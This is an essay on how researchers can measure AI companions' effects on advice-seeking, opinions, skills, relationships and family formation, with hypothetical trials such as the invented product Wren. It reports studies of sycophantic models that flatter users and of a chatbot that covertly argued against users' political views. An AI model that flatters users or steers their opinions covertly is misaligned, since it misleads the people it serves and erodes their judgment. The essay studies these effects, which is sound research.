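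Users may not notice that an AI is taking their side. Stanford (2026) describes someone who asked whether it was wrong to have pretended to be unemployed for two years in front of a girlfriend. The model called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand the relationship. Models rarely said outright that users were right, and participants often described supportive models as objective or fair. Researchers therefore can't rely on users to report sycophancy and need to grade the conversations.

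### Criticism of the sycophancy study

In a letter later published in *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University questioned the comparison with humans. Simanaitis Says' *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (2026) quotes Meng's argument that top-rated comments from strangers may not reflect how people talk in real life, where humans flatter each other too. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic, which might make people less willing to use it.

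Cheng and colleagues replied in *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response* that no single human comparison is right, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outside opinion. Their results held when they used paid online raters instead of Reddit users. They agreed that friends might respond differently, but said nobody yet knows whether that would widen or narrow the gap.

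I think Meng is right that friends are the better comparison for an AI companion. Martin's friends might well have taken his side against his sister. But they would also have known her and had to put up with him if he was wrong. The comparison with humans matters less for the experiments, because both groups used an AI.

A bigger limitation is that the experiments had no neutral AI, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from support making people stubborn and how much from criticism making them contrite. Cheng and colleagues report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

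A later set of studies, which shares some authors, did use a neutral AI. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 1,099 people discussed a conflict with either a sycophantic AI or one that presented several points of view. After one conversation, the sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This finding doesn't contradict the earlier result, because blame and willingness to apologise are different measures, but it suggests that criticism may have caused a good part of the earlier difference.

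Willingness to apologise also isn't always a benefit. Other people had already judged the participant to be in the wrong in the imagined dilemmas, but nobody had done so in the real conflicts, where some participants may have been right not to apologise. A long-term study could ask an independent panel to read an account of each dispute, preferably with the other person's version, and check whether users apologise more when the panel thinks they should.

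### Whom people ask

If an AI gives someone poor advice about a quarrel, a friend may talk him out of following it, but not if he has stopped asking friends. Ibrahim and colleagues tested this by assigning 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to none. Those with an AI discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks.

People generally preferred to ask friends and family for advice, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a 7-point scale with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. By the end, people using the sycophantic AI were almost as inclined to ask it as to ask friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 with the neutral AI). They spent no less time with others, so a study that measured only time spent with others would have missed these differences.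 The AI didn't remember earlier conversations, and a companion that did might have had a larger effect.

These answers concern what people felt inclined to do. To measure what they did, researchers can ask about the last three decisions that mattered to them: whom they talked to, whether that was before or after they had made up their minds, and whether anyone disagreed. The timing matters because someone who consults four friends after handing in her notice is looking for reassurance. Whether any of the people consulted was willing to object matters more than how many there were, since adding three people who always agree with her gives her little more protection than consulting the AI alone.

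### Five days with a model that knows the user

Companies increasingly let an AI remember its users, which could make its advice better and more persuasive. In the UK advice trial, giving GPT-4o people's personal details raised reported uptake of its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. Personalisation also improved well-being slightly compared with unpersonalised advice, but not compared with talking about a hobby.

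In a September 2026 study of repeated use, Akbulut and colleagues randomly assigned people to one of three versions of a chatbot, and 992 completed a 15-to-20-minute conversation about relationships on each of five days. One version received summaries of the earlier conversations, one received a profile based on a long questionnaire, and one received no information about the user.

Most changes came from repeated use, whichever version people had. They felt closer to the chatbot each day, found it more competent and became more willing to act on its suggestions. Personalisation at first reduced that willingness, by 0.34 points with memory and 0.39 with a profile. The gap between the profile and the unpersonalised version then closed by about 0.05 points per session, so by the fifth day it was roughly

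−0.39 + (4 × 0.05) = −0.19 points,

or half its original size. A one-day study would have suggested that personalisation makes people more cautious, when much of that caution may wear off within a week.

The researchers suspect that people found it presumptuous when a new chatbot seemed to know them. That can't explain the result for the version with memory, which had nothing to remember on the first day. Both personalised versions had extra instructions about tailoring their replies, and Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that these instructions may be responsible.

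After five days, people with the unpersonalised and memory versions felt less comfortable than before asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice. People with the profile version showed no such drop. But no group went without an AI, and five days of thinking about their relationships might by itself make people more reluctant to discuss them.

Personalisation had no significant effect on people's confidence in their own abilities or on whether they regretted what they had shared or decided, but five days is very early to ask about regret. The memory version led people to reveal more about themselves over the days, although they didn't rate their conversations as more intimate. People may not notice how much an AI is learning about them, which is another reason to check logs as well as questionnaires.

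### Whether people can still decide alone

Confidence in one's abilities is a poor measure of skill. A man may feel more confident than ever that he can handle his sister because an AI has written his last 40 messages to her. To find out whether he can, researchers have to take the AI away for an hour and give him a relevant task.

Researchers could give participants an unfamiliar dilemma before the study and a new one after six and twelve months, each time asking them to decide what to do, explain why and write a message to the person affected. Judges who don't know which group an answer came from would score whether the writer considered more than one option, saw the other person's side and noticed what information was missing. Researchers should randomize the order of the dilemmas in case one is easier.

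The change in skill caused by the AI is

(unaided score after − unaided score before, with AI) − (the same difference without AI).

Suppose people with an AI go from 60 to 55 on the unaided task while the comparison group goes from 60 to 62. The people with the AI are then 7 points below where they would have been without it. If they score 75 when the AI helps them, a study that tested only aided decisions would report a gain of 15 points.

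Whether losing a skill matters depends on the skill. Few of us mind that we can no longer do long division, and someone with a permanent and reliable source of help may reasonably let a skill go. But an AI companion can change or close with little warning, and people can't consult one in the middle of a face-to-face argument. I would therefore treat a loss of skill in talking to people as more serious than a loss of skill in comparing mortgages.

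### Changes of opinion nobody asked for

An AI can also influence people on matters they never meant to discuss. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, usefully distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which uses deception to bypass that scrutiny.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the most direct test of covert influence over a longer period. The eight-week experiment had 3,160 participants. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

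The covert arguments shifted opinion by 0.034 SD, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question, while the single open conversation shifted it by 0.36 SD, or 21 points. The strength of open persuasion is unsurprising, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI persuades better than skilled humans. The researchers conclude that experiments with assigned debates probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbot users don't ordinarily have to sit through a debate.

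This is reassuring about politics, but less so about long relationships. If the three groups were about equal in size, the result is consistent with an effect of up to roughly 0.1 SD. Even 0.034 SD every eight weeks would add up to about 0.22 SD in a year if none of it faded, though nobody knows whether it would fade. Most importantly, an economic policy probably comes up only now and then, while loneliness, family and love come up every evening with an AI partner. Martin, for example, has changed his mind about whether human partners are worth the trouble, without ever asking about it.

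Researchers can adapt the design without making any AI argue for a position. Before people receive an AI, researchers record their opinions on about 20 subjects, including some in which the company has an interest, such as whether AI relationships are as good as human ones. They separately ask the AI for its position on each. Later they check whether users' opinions have moved further towards the AI's than those of people without it. The direction matters because if half the users become more favourable to marriage and half become less favourable by the same amount, the average won't change. Researchers can then use conversation logs to see which subjects the user raised and which the AI introduced.

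People's confidence in their opinions is also worth measuring, because someone may hold the same opinion as before and be much easier to talk out of it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that conversations with AI lowered people's confidence in their political beliefs for up to 21 days.

Researchers can test whether an AI's influence depends on people being unaware of it by telling some of them about it. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants read beforehand that a chatbot would try to persuade them, along with its exact instructions. This reduced persuasion on all 60 UK policy issues tested, while a simple label had little effect. If an AI companion's influence on Martin also shrank after he read its instructions, some of that influence had depended on his not knowing them.

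### A questionnaire for someone who asked about leaving a job

Suppose Ruth, a hospital pharmacist, asks her AI in March whether she should resign. On the scales Luettgau and colleagues used, a career move is highly consequential and a job change is moderately reversible, so the follow-up should last at least a year. Ruth has agreed to answer questions when she makes a big decision, and she receives the first ones before the AI replies.

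| When | Question | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI replies | From 0 (certainly stay) to 100 (certainly leave), which way are you leaning, and how sure are you? | Her own starting view |
| Before the AI replies | What three things do you most want from work in a year's time, and how much does each matter? | Goals the AI hasn't yet influenced |
| The same evening | Which way are you leaning now, and what are your main reasons? | How far the conversation moved her |
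| After 3 weeks | What did the AI suggest, and have you done it? | Uptake, as a measure of exposure |
| After 3 weeks | Whom else did you ask, when, and did anyone disagree? | Range of people consulted |
| After 3 and 12 months | How far have you got with each of your original goals, from −2 (much worse) to +2 (much better)? | Progress |
| After 3 and 12 months | Knowing only what you knew in March, would you decide the same way again? | Regret about the decision |
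| After 3 and 12 months | Are you glad about how things turned out? | Regret about the result |
| After 12 months | A friend is thinking of resigning. Without using AI, how would you help her decide? | Skill |

There are two questions about regret because a good decision can turn out badly. If Ruth's new employer goes bankrupt in June, she may regret the result and still think she chose well. If she says she ignored her doubts because the AI was so encouraging, that is evidence against the advice.

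Ruth's goals were to work fewer weekends, which made up 50% of what she cared about, to keep her income (30%) and to have time to teach (20%). A year later she has left, and rates them +1, −1 and +2. Her score is

(0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × −1) + (0.2 × 2) = 0.6.

She is closer to what she wanted, but she might have scored higher if she had stayed, or if she had talked to her sister instead of an AI. No questionnaire can show how one person would have scored otherwise. Researchers need to study many people facing similar decisions, giving a random half the AI's advice and the other half a worksheet that takes them through the same choice. If the AI group averages 0.6 and the worksheet group averages 0.5, the AI added about 0.1 compared with the worksheet, regardless of how much of its advice people followed.

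If Ruth has new goals by then, she should still rate the original three, then add the new ones and say where each came from. If she now wants to start a business and the AI first suggested it, that goal deserves a closer look, though it may still be a good one.

Such a study has to be large. If the true rates of regret are 20% in the worksheet group and 25% in the AI group, researchers would need about 1,090 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few researchers could recruit that many people about to resign, so it makes sense to ask the same questions about other major decisions, such as moving house or ending a relationship, and analyse the results together.

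## Measuring effects on partnership and family formation

Effects on family formation take longer to measure than any other outcome, and people disagree about whether researchers should measure them at all. A woman who starts talking to an AI partner at 28 may be 40 before she knows whether it affected her chances of having a family. Ruth, by contrast, could tell within a year whether leaving the hospital had brought her closer to what she wanted.

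### Whether family life belongs among the outcomes

Many people want a partner and children, and would consider never having them one of the biggest losses of their lives. The effects also last. A woman whose AI partner keeps her content from 35 to 40 can stop using it at 41, but by then she may no longer be able to have a child. Other people are affected too, including users' spouses who have never used the AI.

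On the other hand, a life without marriage or children can be very good, and researchers who counted every wedding as a success would be imposing their own view. They would also misjudge some cases. If an AI helps a woman recognise that her husband is abusive and she leaves him, she is better off even though the number of married people falls. The objection is stronger if a company trains an AI to score well on such a measure, because the AI might encourage people to accept proposals they should refuse.

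A reasonable middle position is to measure whether people reach the family life they say they want. Martin hoped to remarry, so remarriage is relevant for him, but not for someone who is happily single. Demographers already compare the number of children people want with the number they have. *Does broadband Internet affect fertility?* (Billari, Giuntella and Stella, 2019) examines whether fast internet helps people have the children they want, assuming that people in countries with low birth rates tend to have fewer than they would like.

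### Comparing desired and achieved family life

Before participants receive an AI, researchers can ask them whether they want a partner, marriage or children, by what age, and how much each matters to them. "No" and "not sure" are acceptable answers. The age matters because a single 22-year-old who wants children in her thirties isn't behind on her own plans.

An AI partner may change what people want, which makes its effects hard to measure. Suppose researchers follow two groups of 100 single people who all want a partner at the start.

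| After two years | With an AI partner | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Have a human partner | 30 | 38 |
| No longer want one | 30 | 12 |
| Still want one | 40 | 50 |

In the AI group, 60 people have what they now want, compared with 50 in the other group. But 30 people in the AI group have what they originally wanted, compared with 38 in the other group. Researchers should report both comparisons, then find out why 18 more people stopped wanting a partner in the AI group than in the other group.

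*The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), an interview study of people in AI romances, asked participants whether they still desired real-life romance and how likely they thought it was. The second question helps interpret the first, because someone who has stopped wanting a partner has probably changed her mind if she thinks she could easily find one, but may have given up if she thinks she has no chance.

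### What is known about AI romantic partners

Nobody has yet shown that AI romantic partners make people more or less likely to date, marry or have children. The evidence consists of interviews and surveys that questioned people once.

Even the number of users is uncertain. Gizmodo's *Is Everyone Really Dating AI Chatbots?* cites a Match.com and Kinsey Institute figure that 16% of adults have interacted with AI as a romantic companion, but points out that respondents decide for themselves what counts.

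Interviews suggest that AI relationships could both help and hinder romantic relationships with people. The 16 young adults in *The Arc of Artificial Romance* said that their AI relationships improved their well-being and taught them social skills, which might make them better partners. They also said that the relationships left them less interested in romance with people and felt like a drug they couldn't quit.

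Some people could also have their AI in mind when they answer survey questions about a partner. The News International's *Can you really fall in love with an AI?* (2026) describes a study of 17 people in AI relationships that included symbolic weddings and plans to have children. *'My Dataset of Love'* (Wang, Pang and Hui, 2025) quotes a woman who considered her AI, rather than her husband, her soulmate. As with the questions about friends, researchers should specify a human partner when they ask about closeness, marriage and plans for children.

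*Secret Soulmates* (Willoughby, Carroll and colleagues, 2026), the largest source on existing couples, surveyed 2,431 Americans aged 18 to 30 who were dating, engaged or married. About 15% said they often chatted with an AI romantic companion, and another 34% had tried it. Married people were more likely to chat often (17%) than people who were dating (13%). Among regular users, 30% said their partner knew nothing about it.

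The Wheatley Institute at Brigham Young University and the Institute for Family Studies published the survey. The Wheatley Institute aims to strengthen family, religion and constitutional government, and the Institute for Family Studies aims to strengthen marriage and family life. They also published the 2025 survey that produced the 19% figure for American adults who have chatted with a simulated romantic partner. The Institute for Family Studies says that survey linked AI companion apps to depression and loneliness. A sponsor's views don't make its data wrong, but both reports call AI romance "counterfeit" before any evidence about its effects.

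In the 2026 survey, about 9% of the sample often chatted and often role-played with an AI companion. The figures below compare this group with everyone else in the sample, adjusting for age, sex, sexual orientation, education and religious attendance.

| Chance of reporting high quality | Everyone else | Regular users |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with the relationship | 49% | 57% |
| Stability of the relationship | 42% | 28% |
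| Communication with the partner | 82% | 74% |

Willoughby and colleagues write that regular use lowered the likelihood of a stable relationship by 46%, but that figure refers to the odds. The probability was lower by 14 percentage points, or about a third, which is still a large difference.

These findings don't show that AI companions destabilise relationships, because people in shaky relationships may turn to an AI. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell which came first, although they write in a summary heading that secret soulmates "decrease the stability" of relationships. The participants came from an opt-in online panel. Some percentages also differ between the summary and the main text. For example, the share of users who wished their partner behaved more like their AI is 50% in one and 60% in the other.

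AI might also help couples. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 38% of people who used AI for personal purposes found it at least moderately helpful for talking about problems in their romantic or sexual relationships. The survey did not measure whether those relationships improved.

Folk and Dunn's year-long panel recorded chatbot use, new relationships and breakups every four months, so it could give early evidence of which came first. Researchers could check whether single people who used chatbots for company were less likely to find a partner by the next survey. But only 979 people completed all four surveys, too few to draw any conclusions about marriage.

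### Why a trial can't measure marriage

For outcomes that either happen or don't, the usual sample-size formula becomes

n per group = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of each group to whom the event happens. Suppose 3% of single people marry in a year, and an AI companion reduces this by a tenth, to 2.7%. The number needed is

7.84 × (0.0291 + 0.0263) / 0.003² ≈ 48,000 people per group.

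That is 96,000 people in total, followed for a year, nearly 100 times as many as completed the MIT and OpenAI trial. The effect would matter a great deal to the people concerned, but it is only about 0.02 SD because most people in both groups stay single in any one year.

A longer study needs fewer people. If the two rates stayed the same for ten years, about 26% of one group and 24% of the other would marry, and around 5,500 people per group would be enough. But no trial could keep a comparison group away from AI companions for ten years.

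Researchers can also measure a more common event. If 20% of single people who want a partner find one within a year, a fall to 18% is also a reduction of a tenth, and detecting it takes about 6,000 people per group, which is still more than most researchers can afford. Trials will mostly have to use outcomes that change sooner, such as dates, the wish for a partner and satisfaction with an existing relationship, and researchers will have to use population data to study marriages and births.

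### What broadband and smartphones did to families

Economists have used population data to study how earlier technologies affected families. They look for cases where something other than people's own wishes determined who got the technology first.

Bellou (2013), in *The Impact of Internet Diffusion on Marriage Rates*, used the uneven spread of home broadband across American states to study its effect on marriage. Her main sample contained about 180,000 white Americans aged 21 to 30, surveyed in 1990–1995, when almost no homes had broadband, and in 2001–2006. She compared changes within each state, so permanent differences between states could not produce the result. Each extra broadband line per 100 people was associated with a rise of 0.53 percentage points in the share who had ever married, or 0.75 points after allowing for each state's existing trend.

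The average state went from about 1 line per 100 people in 2000 to 14 in 2005, so the smaller estimate implies a rise of

13 × 0.53 ≈ 7 percentage points.

Bellou estimates that broadband made marriage rates 13% to 30% higher than they would otherwise have been. Other changes in the same states at the same time might explain the difference, so she ran two kinds of check. She tested whether the later spread of broadband "predicted" marriages before broadband existed, which would suggest that those states already differed. She also used only the part of broadband's spread that could be predicted from the spread of household telephones in 1955, since marriage trends in 2005 can't have influenced who had a telephone fifty years earlier. Both checks supported her conclusion.

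Bellou also found that broadband reduced the time young people spent socialising. Yet there were more marriages, perhaps because people were finding partners online. A researcher in 2001 who had measured only social displacement would probably have predicted fewer marriages.

To estimate broadband's effects in Germany, Billari and colleagues used the distance between each home and its telephone exchange, which affected whether the home could get broadband. According to their summary, *Does broadband Internet affect fertility in Germany?*, access raised the chance of a birth by 13.3 percentage points among highly educated women aged 25 to 45, but had no significant effect among less educated women. Marriage didn't change significantly. Access also made the highly educated women 29 percentage points more likely to work from home, which probably explains the increase in births, since it made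 it easier to combine a job with another child. The estimate for births applies to households whose access depended on distance, and its direction is more believable than its size because the effect is so large.

By contrast, Guldi and Herbst (2015), in *Offline Effects of Online Connecting*, attribute at least 13% of the fall in American teenage births between 1999 and 2007 to broadband.

Smartphones seem to have reduced births more widely. Until February 2011, Americans could use an iPhone only with the phone company AT&T. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) compared counties where AT&T's mobile internet reached more than 90% of people with counties where it reached fewer than 10%. They estimate that access to the iPhone reduced births by 4.5% to 8% among women aged 15 to 19 and by 3.2% to 6.6% among those aged 20 to 24. As a check, they repeated the analysis with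 the coverage of Verizon and Sprint, which didn't yet sell the iPhone, and found no effect.

In ProMarket's *America's Most Effective Birth Control Wasn't a Policy. It Was a Phone* (2026), one of the researchers cautions that the study's design shows the iPhone reduced births, but not how. The effect was concentrated among young women and unintended births. Many of these women may have ended up closer to the family life they wanted, even though a count of births would show a loss.

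Faster mobile internet may have reduced marriage as well. Hudson and Moscoso Boedo (2026), in *Wide and Shallow*, used the slower spread of 4G networks over rugged land to estimate that full 4G coverage between the ages of 18 and 25 lowered the share of women who had ever married by 0.34, apparently 34 percentage points. An effect that large is hard to believe, since the share of all American adults aged 25 to 44 who were married fell by only 10 points between 2003 and 2024. The effect may also differ by education. VerBruggen, in *Is High Speed Internet the Reason You’re Not Married?*, reports that early 4G was associated with lower marriage rates among men without a college degree, but not among graduates.

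These studies suggest that a plausible story is a poor basis for predicting the effect of AI companions. Home broadband and smartphones both gave people more to do online, yet marriages rose with broadband and appear to have fallen with smartphones. The same technology also affected teenagers and women in their thirties differently, so a study of AI companions should report results separately by age group and education level.

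### How the nearer outcomes could mislead

Counting dates or sexual partners can mislead researchers about whether people will form long-term relationships. In *The Impact of Dating Apps on Young Adults*, Büyükeren, Makarin and Xiong (2026) studied the arrival of Tinder at American colleges, using the fact that the company first marketed it to fraternities and sororities. Sexual activity rose sharply and stayed higher, but there was little effect on the formation of long-term relationships.

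| Nearer outcome | How it could mislead | What to record as well |
|---|---|---|
| Number of dates | People may go on more first dates without finding anyone | Relationships that last six months |
| Wish for a partner | It may rise because the AI leaves people lonely, or fall because they have given up | How likely they think a relationship is, and why |
| Satisfaction with a partner | An AI may make it easier to put up with or ignore a problem | Communication, stability and the partner's own answers |
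| Time with other people | People may meet a partner online while seeing fewer friends | Where new couples met |

Measuring satisfaction alone can be misleading. In the survey of young couples, regular AI users were more satisfied with their relationships, but the difference came only from questions about physical intimacy, and they reported worse communication and less stability. If a trial had measured only satisfaction, the company could have advertised its companion as good for couples.

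Researchers can check whether an earlier outcome, such as the number of dates, is a good proxy for partnership by following some participants for another three to five years. The groups being compared must differ in the same direction on both outcomes. If an AI increases dates by 20% but doesn't increase partnerships, dates are a poor proxy when evaluating that product, even if people who date more are more likely to find a partner.

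Population data also have limits. AI companions arrived on phones that people already had, so no map like AT&T's separates places that had them from places that didn't. Effects on a minority are also hard to see in national figures. If 5% of single people have an AI partner and having one reduces their chance of marrying by a tenth, the overall rate falls from 3% to 2.985%. Detecting that would take about 20 million people in each group, and a change in rents or wages could easily hide it.

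Linking individual records would work better. Researchers could ask people in trials and panel studies for permission to look up their marriages, divorces and children in official registers, in countries that allow it. They could then follow people for decades at little cost, even those who stop answering questionnaires. Registers don't record what people wanted, or which couples live together without marrying, so researchers would still need a short survey every few years.

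## Combining the measures into a verdict

After a year of follow-up, researchers will have results for well-being, social ties, dependence and decisions, but most marriages and births will come later. These results can easily conflict. Petrova (2026), in *Study finds AI companions boost mental health while damaging offline connections*, describes research in which AI companions improved people's mental health but may have harmed their relationships with other people. The verdict on whether such a product does more good than harm can depend as much on how the results are combined as on the results themselves.

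### Three verdicts on one invented product

In a hypothetical trial of Wren, an invented AI companion, 5,000 people used it for a year and 5,000 others went without it.

| Outcome after a year | Effect of Wren | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Well-being | +0.08 SD | +0.04 to +0.12 SD |
| Time with people in person | 6 minutes a day less | 1 to 11 minutes less |
| People with signs of dependence on an AI | 4 more in 100 | 3 to 5 more in 100 |

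One way to reach a verdict is to add everything up. This requires a common unit and a weight for each outcome. Suppose time with people has a standard deviation of 120 minutes a day, so that 6 minutes is 0.05 SD. Suppose also that a panel of ordinary people decides that time with others matters half as much as well-being, SD for SD, and that becoming dependent is as bad as losing half an SD of well-being. The total is

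0.08 − (0.5 × 0.05) − (0.04 × 0.5) = +0.035 SD,

so Wren passes.

A weighted sum uses all the results, and it doesn't let a trivial harm outweigh a large benefit. It also makes the trade-offs explicit, so anyone who disagrees with the panel can use their own weights. If time with people counted more than 1.2 times as much as well-being, for example, Wren's total would be negative.

That is also its main weakness, because a company that chooses the weights after seeing the results can get whichever answer it likes. The total can also include the same benefit or harm twice. If Wren's maker added a second mood questionnaire that also showed a gain of 0.08 SD, the total would rise to 0.115, though nobody would be happier. A man who feels worse because he sees less of his friends already has a lower well-being score, so subtracting the lost time as well makes sense only if friendship matters to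 him beyond how it makes him feel.

Another method is to choose one main outcome and set guardrails, which are limits on harm that must hold however large the gains elsewhere. Suppose a product must improve well-being without reducing people's time with others by more than 5 minutes a day or making more than 6 extra people in 100 dependent. Wren reduces time with others by 6 minutes a day, so it fails.

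Guardrails suit harms that people wouldn't agree to trade away, and they are easy to explain. But the details matter. If a product failed only when a trial proved that it had crossed the limit, a company could pass by running a trial too small to prove anything. It is safer to require the whole plausible range to lie inside the limit. This is expensive, because even a product that cost people no time at all would need a trial of about

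15.68 / (5/120)² ≈ 9,000 people per group

to have an 80% chance of passing. In a trial the size of Wren's, its chance would be only about 55%. Each additional guardrail makes a false alarm more likely. If a harmless product has an 80% chance of passing each of five guardrails, and the results are independent, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. Two or three guardrails are therefore better than ten.

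Companies can game guardrails by staying just inside them. A product that takes 4.9 minutes a day from people and barely improves their well-being would pass, while one that takes 5.1 minutes and greatly improves it would fail. A company could also shift the harm to something the guardrail doesn't cover, for example if its users kept meeting friends but stopped phoning them.

The third method is to publish the table of results without a total and let people judge for themselves, since no single set of weights would suit everyone. A housebound widower has little time with others to lose, so he might reasonably choose Wren, while a student in her first term might not.

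But a company can advertise the first row and leave out the other two, or add so many flattering rows that few people find the bad ones. An outside body can prevent some of this by specifying the rows, their order and the units. Even with a table, a health service still has to decide whether to offer Wren to its patients.

For decisions like that, guardrails with one main outcome seem the best choice, provided the full table is published with the verdict. The benefits in trials so far have mostly been small average gains across many people, whereas the worst harms probably fall on a few. A weighted sum lets those gains offset the harms, even though the people harmed never agreed to that. The sum is still useful as a check on the limits. For example, if a product improved well-being by 0.5 SD but failed because of one extra minute a day, the limit would be too strict.

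### When the average hides who loses

Suppose Wren affects two kinds of user differently. The 80% who already have plenty of friends and family around them gain 0.12 SD of well-being, and the 20% who are isolated lose 0.08 SD. The average is still

(0.8 × 0.12) − (0.2 × 0.08) = 0.08 SD.

Many people think that the well-being of those who are worse off should count for more, a view that philosophers call prioritarianism. If each isolated person counts k times, the weighted average becomes

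(0.8 × 0.12 − k × 0.2 × 0.08) / (0.8 + 0.2k).

Counting isolated people three times reduces the average to 0.034 SD, which is still positive. The total turns negative only if isolated people count more than six times as much as everyone else. If the verdict rests on a weighted sum of well-being, Wren will therefore pass under almost any weights that people would accept, even though it makes one user in five worse off.

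A guardrail that allowed isolated people to lose no more than 0.05 SD would catch this, and Wren would fail. But researchers would need about 2,450 isolated people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a loss of 0.08 SD, and Wren's trial had only 1,000. The trial's plausible range for them would run from a loss of 0.17 SD to a gain of 0.01, so a company could truthfully say it had found no significant harm. Researchers should recruit extra isolated people, then adjust the overall average so that they count in proportion to their real numbers.

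Before anyone receives the AI, they also have to decide who counts as isolated, for example by a score below 12 on the Lubben scale. Other ways of dividing users are more interesting but less suitable for a verdict. Sahandi and Banks point out that a pattern found across a whole sample may not describe any group within it, and they sorted AI users into five types, from people who treat it as a useful object to people with an intimate bond. In a trial, however, the AI may have caused that bond. If unhappy users never form one, comparing only users who did with people who have no AI would make the product look better than it is.

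### Whether companions widen social inequality

The Wren example follows an argument in "How AI companions could deepen social inequality", which Zhang Qiyang of Singapore Management University, Zhang Renwen and Liu Nan published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in September 2026. SmarterArticles' *The Loneliness Divide* (2026) describes the paper as a framework based on existing evidence, with no new trial.

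The paper argues that people with strong social ties use AI companions as a supplement, for example to rehearse a difficult conversation before having it with a brother. People who are isolated, or who can't easily get mental health care, are more likely to use the AI as a substitute. They then get less practice with people, their social skills decline and they find it harder to make friends, so the gap between the two groups widens. The paper also borrows a model from safety science in which harm occurs when weaknesses in several layers of protection line up. It identifies regulation as the layer with the most pressing weakness.

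Even if isolated people use companions more for company, companions don't necessarily affect them worse than they affect other people. If 30% of isolated people and 10% of everyone else had a companion that made each user 0.05 SD lonelier, the gap in average loneliness between the two groups would widen by 0.01 SD. It would narrow by the same amount if the companion made each user 0.05 SD less lonely.

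Reasonable evidence supports the first claim. Stanford (2026) reports on a study of 1,131 Character.AI users, 244 of whom shared their conversations. According to SmarterArticles, users with smaller social networks were more likely to name companionship as their main reason for using it.

The evidence for the second claim is mixed. In the same study, people who opened up to chatbots about personal matters sometimes felt worse, but a survey can't show whether the chatbot was the reason. In an older precedent, the psychologist Robert Kraut and his colleagues found in 1998 that new internet users became slightly lonelier and more depressed. When they went back to the same households, most of the harm had disappeared. But in a second, larger sample, reported in 2002, they found a pattern they called the rich-get-richer model, in which internet use predicted better outcomes for extraverts and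 people with more social support, and worse outcomes for introverts and people with less.

SmarterArticles argues that AI companions should make the pattern stronger, because a lonely person in a 1990s chat room was at least talking to people. That is plausible, but Kraut's first result mostly faded within a few years, so his work supports caution in both directions.

However, some evidence suggests that lonely people can benefit. Lonely students gained the most from Kai, the mental health chatbot, though Kai has a therapeutic purpose that most companions lack. In a 2024 study of 1,006 students who had used Replika for at least a month, 90% were lonely, and 30 said without being asked that Replika had stopped them from thinking about suicide. This possible benefit is serious, and it went to the kind of people Zhang and colleagues worry about. But the study missed anyone who quit Replika in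 disappointment within the first month, and its results may also reflect how many lonely people had nobody else to turn to.

The inequality argument is a good reason to report results for isolated people separately, but nobody has yet shown that companions widen the gap in social ties between isolated and well-connected people. The effect may also differ between products, and one that encourages an isolated man to ring his sister could narrow the gap. A direct test would randomly assign companions to people in both groups, then check after a year whether the gap had grown.

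### A separate verdict for children

Researchers should reach a separate verdict for children, because if they average children's results with adults', a benefit to 900 adults could hide a harm to 100 children. Children are also still learning how to make friends and have less experience to help them judge what an AI offers, so their approval is weaker evidence than an adult's.

The main studies of adults can neither confirm nor refute claims about the risks of AI companions to minors. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* notes that the MIT and OpenAI trial excluded people under 18. It also quotes the conclusion of Common Sense Media, a group that advises families about technology, that companions carry "unacceptable risks for teen users" and that nobody under 18 should use them.

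A product for adults can reasonably stay on sale while its effects remain uncertain. Before offering a product to children, though, a company should have to show that the product stays within the guardrails, and they should be stricter than those for adults and include sleep and time with friends. Researchers can't show that a product is safe for children unless some children use it. A trial could start with older teenagers who already use companions, with consent from them and their parents, and vary how the AI behaves instead of introducing it to children who have never had one.

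California has set limits without waiting for evidence about outcomes. Under Adam's Law (GovBuddy, *SB 1119*, 2026), companion chatbots for children must by default limit use to one hour at a time and two hours a day, and must keep push notifications and memory of past conversations switched off. Only a parent can change these settings. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, flattering the child excessively or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

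A two-hour limit applies equally to a child who practises French and one who has stopped seeing friends, but it is a defensible precaution until there is better evidence. The limits may help produce that evidence. Most of them start on July 1, 2027, so researchers could start following teenagers in California and in states without such limits before that date, and compare how their friendships and sleep change. The comparison would fail if companies applied California's settings across the country.

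### Writing the rule before seeing the data

Whether Wren passes depends on the method, the weights and the groups, so before researchers see the results, they should write a rule that fixes all three and deposit a dated copy in a public registry. Wren's researchers might have written the following rule.

| Part of the rule | What it specifies |
|---|---|
| Main outcome | WHO-5 after 12 months, compared with people who carry on without Wren |
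| Smallest worthwhile benefit | 0.05 SD, with the whole plausible range above zero |
| Guardrails for everyone | The plausible range must exclude a loss of more than 5 minutes a day with people, and more than 6 extra people in 100 with signs of dependence |
| Guardrail for isolated people | The plausible range must exclude a loss of well-being greater than 0.05 SD |
| Missing answers | The verdict must stay the same if people who left the study did 0.2 SD worse than those who stayed |
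| Children | Not part of this trial, so the verdict doesn't apply to them |

By this rule, Wren provides a worthwhile benefit but fails the guardrail on time with people. It also fails the guardrail for isolated people if the difference between users is real.

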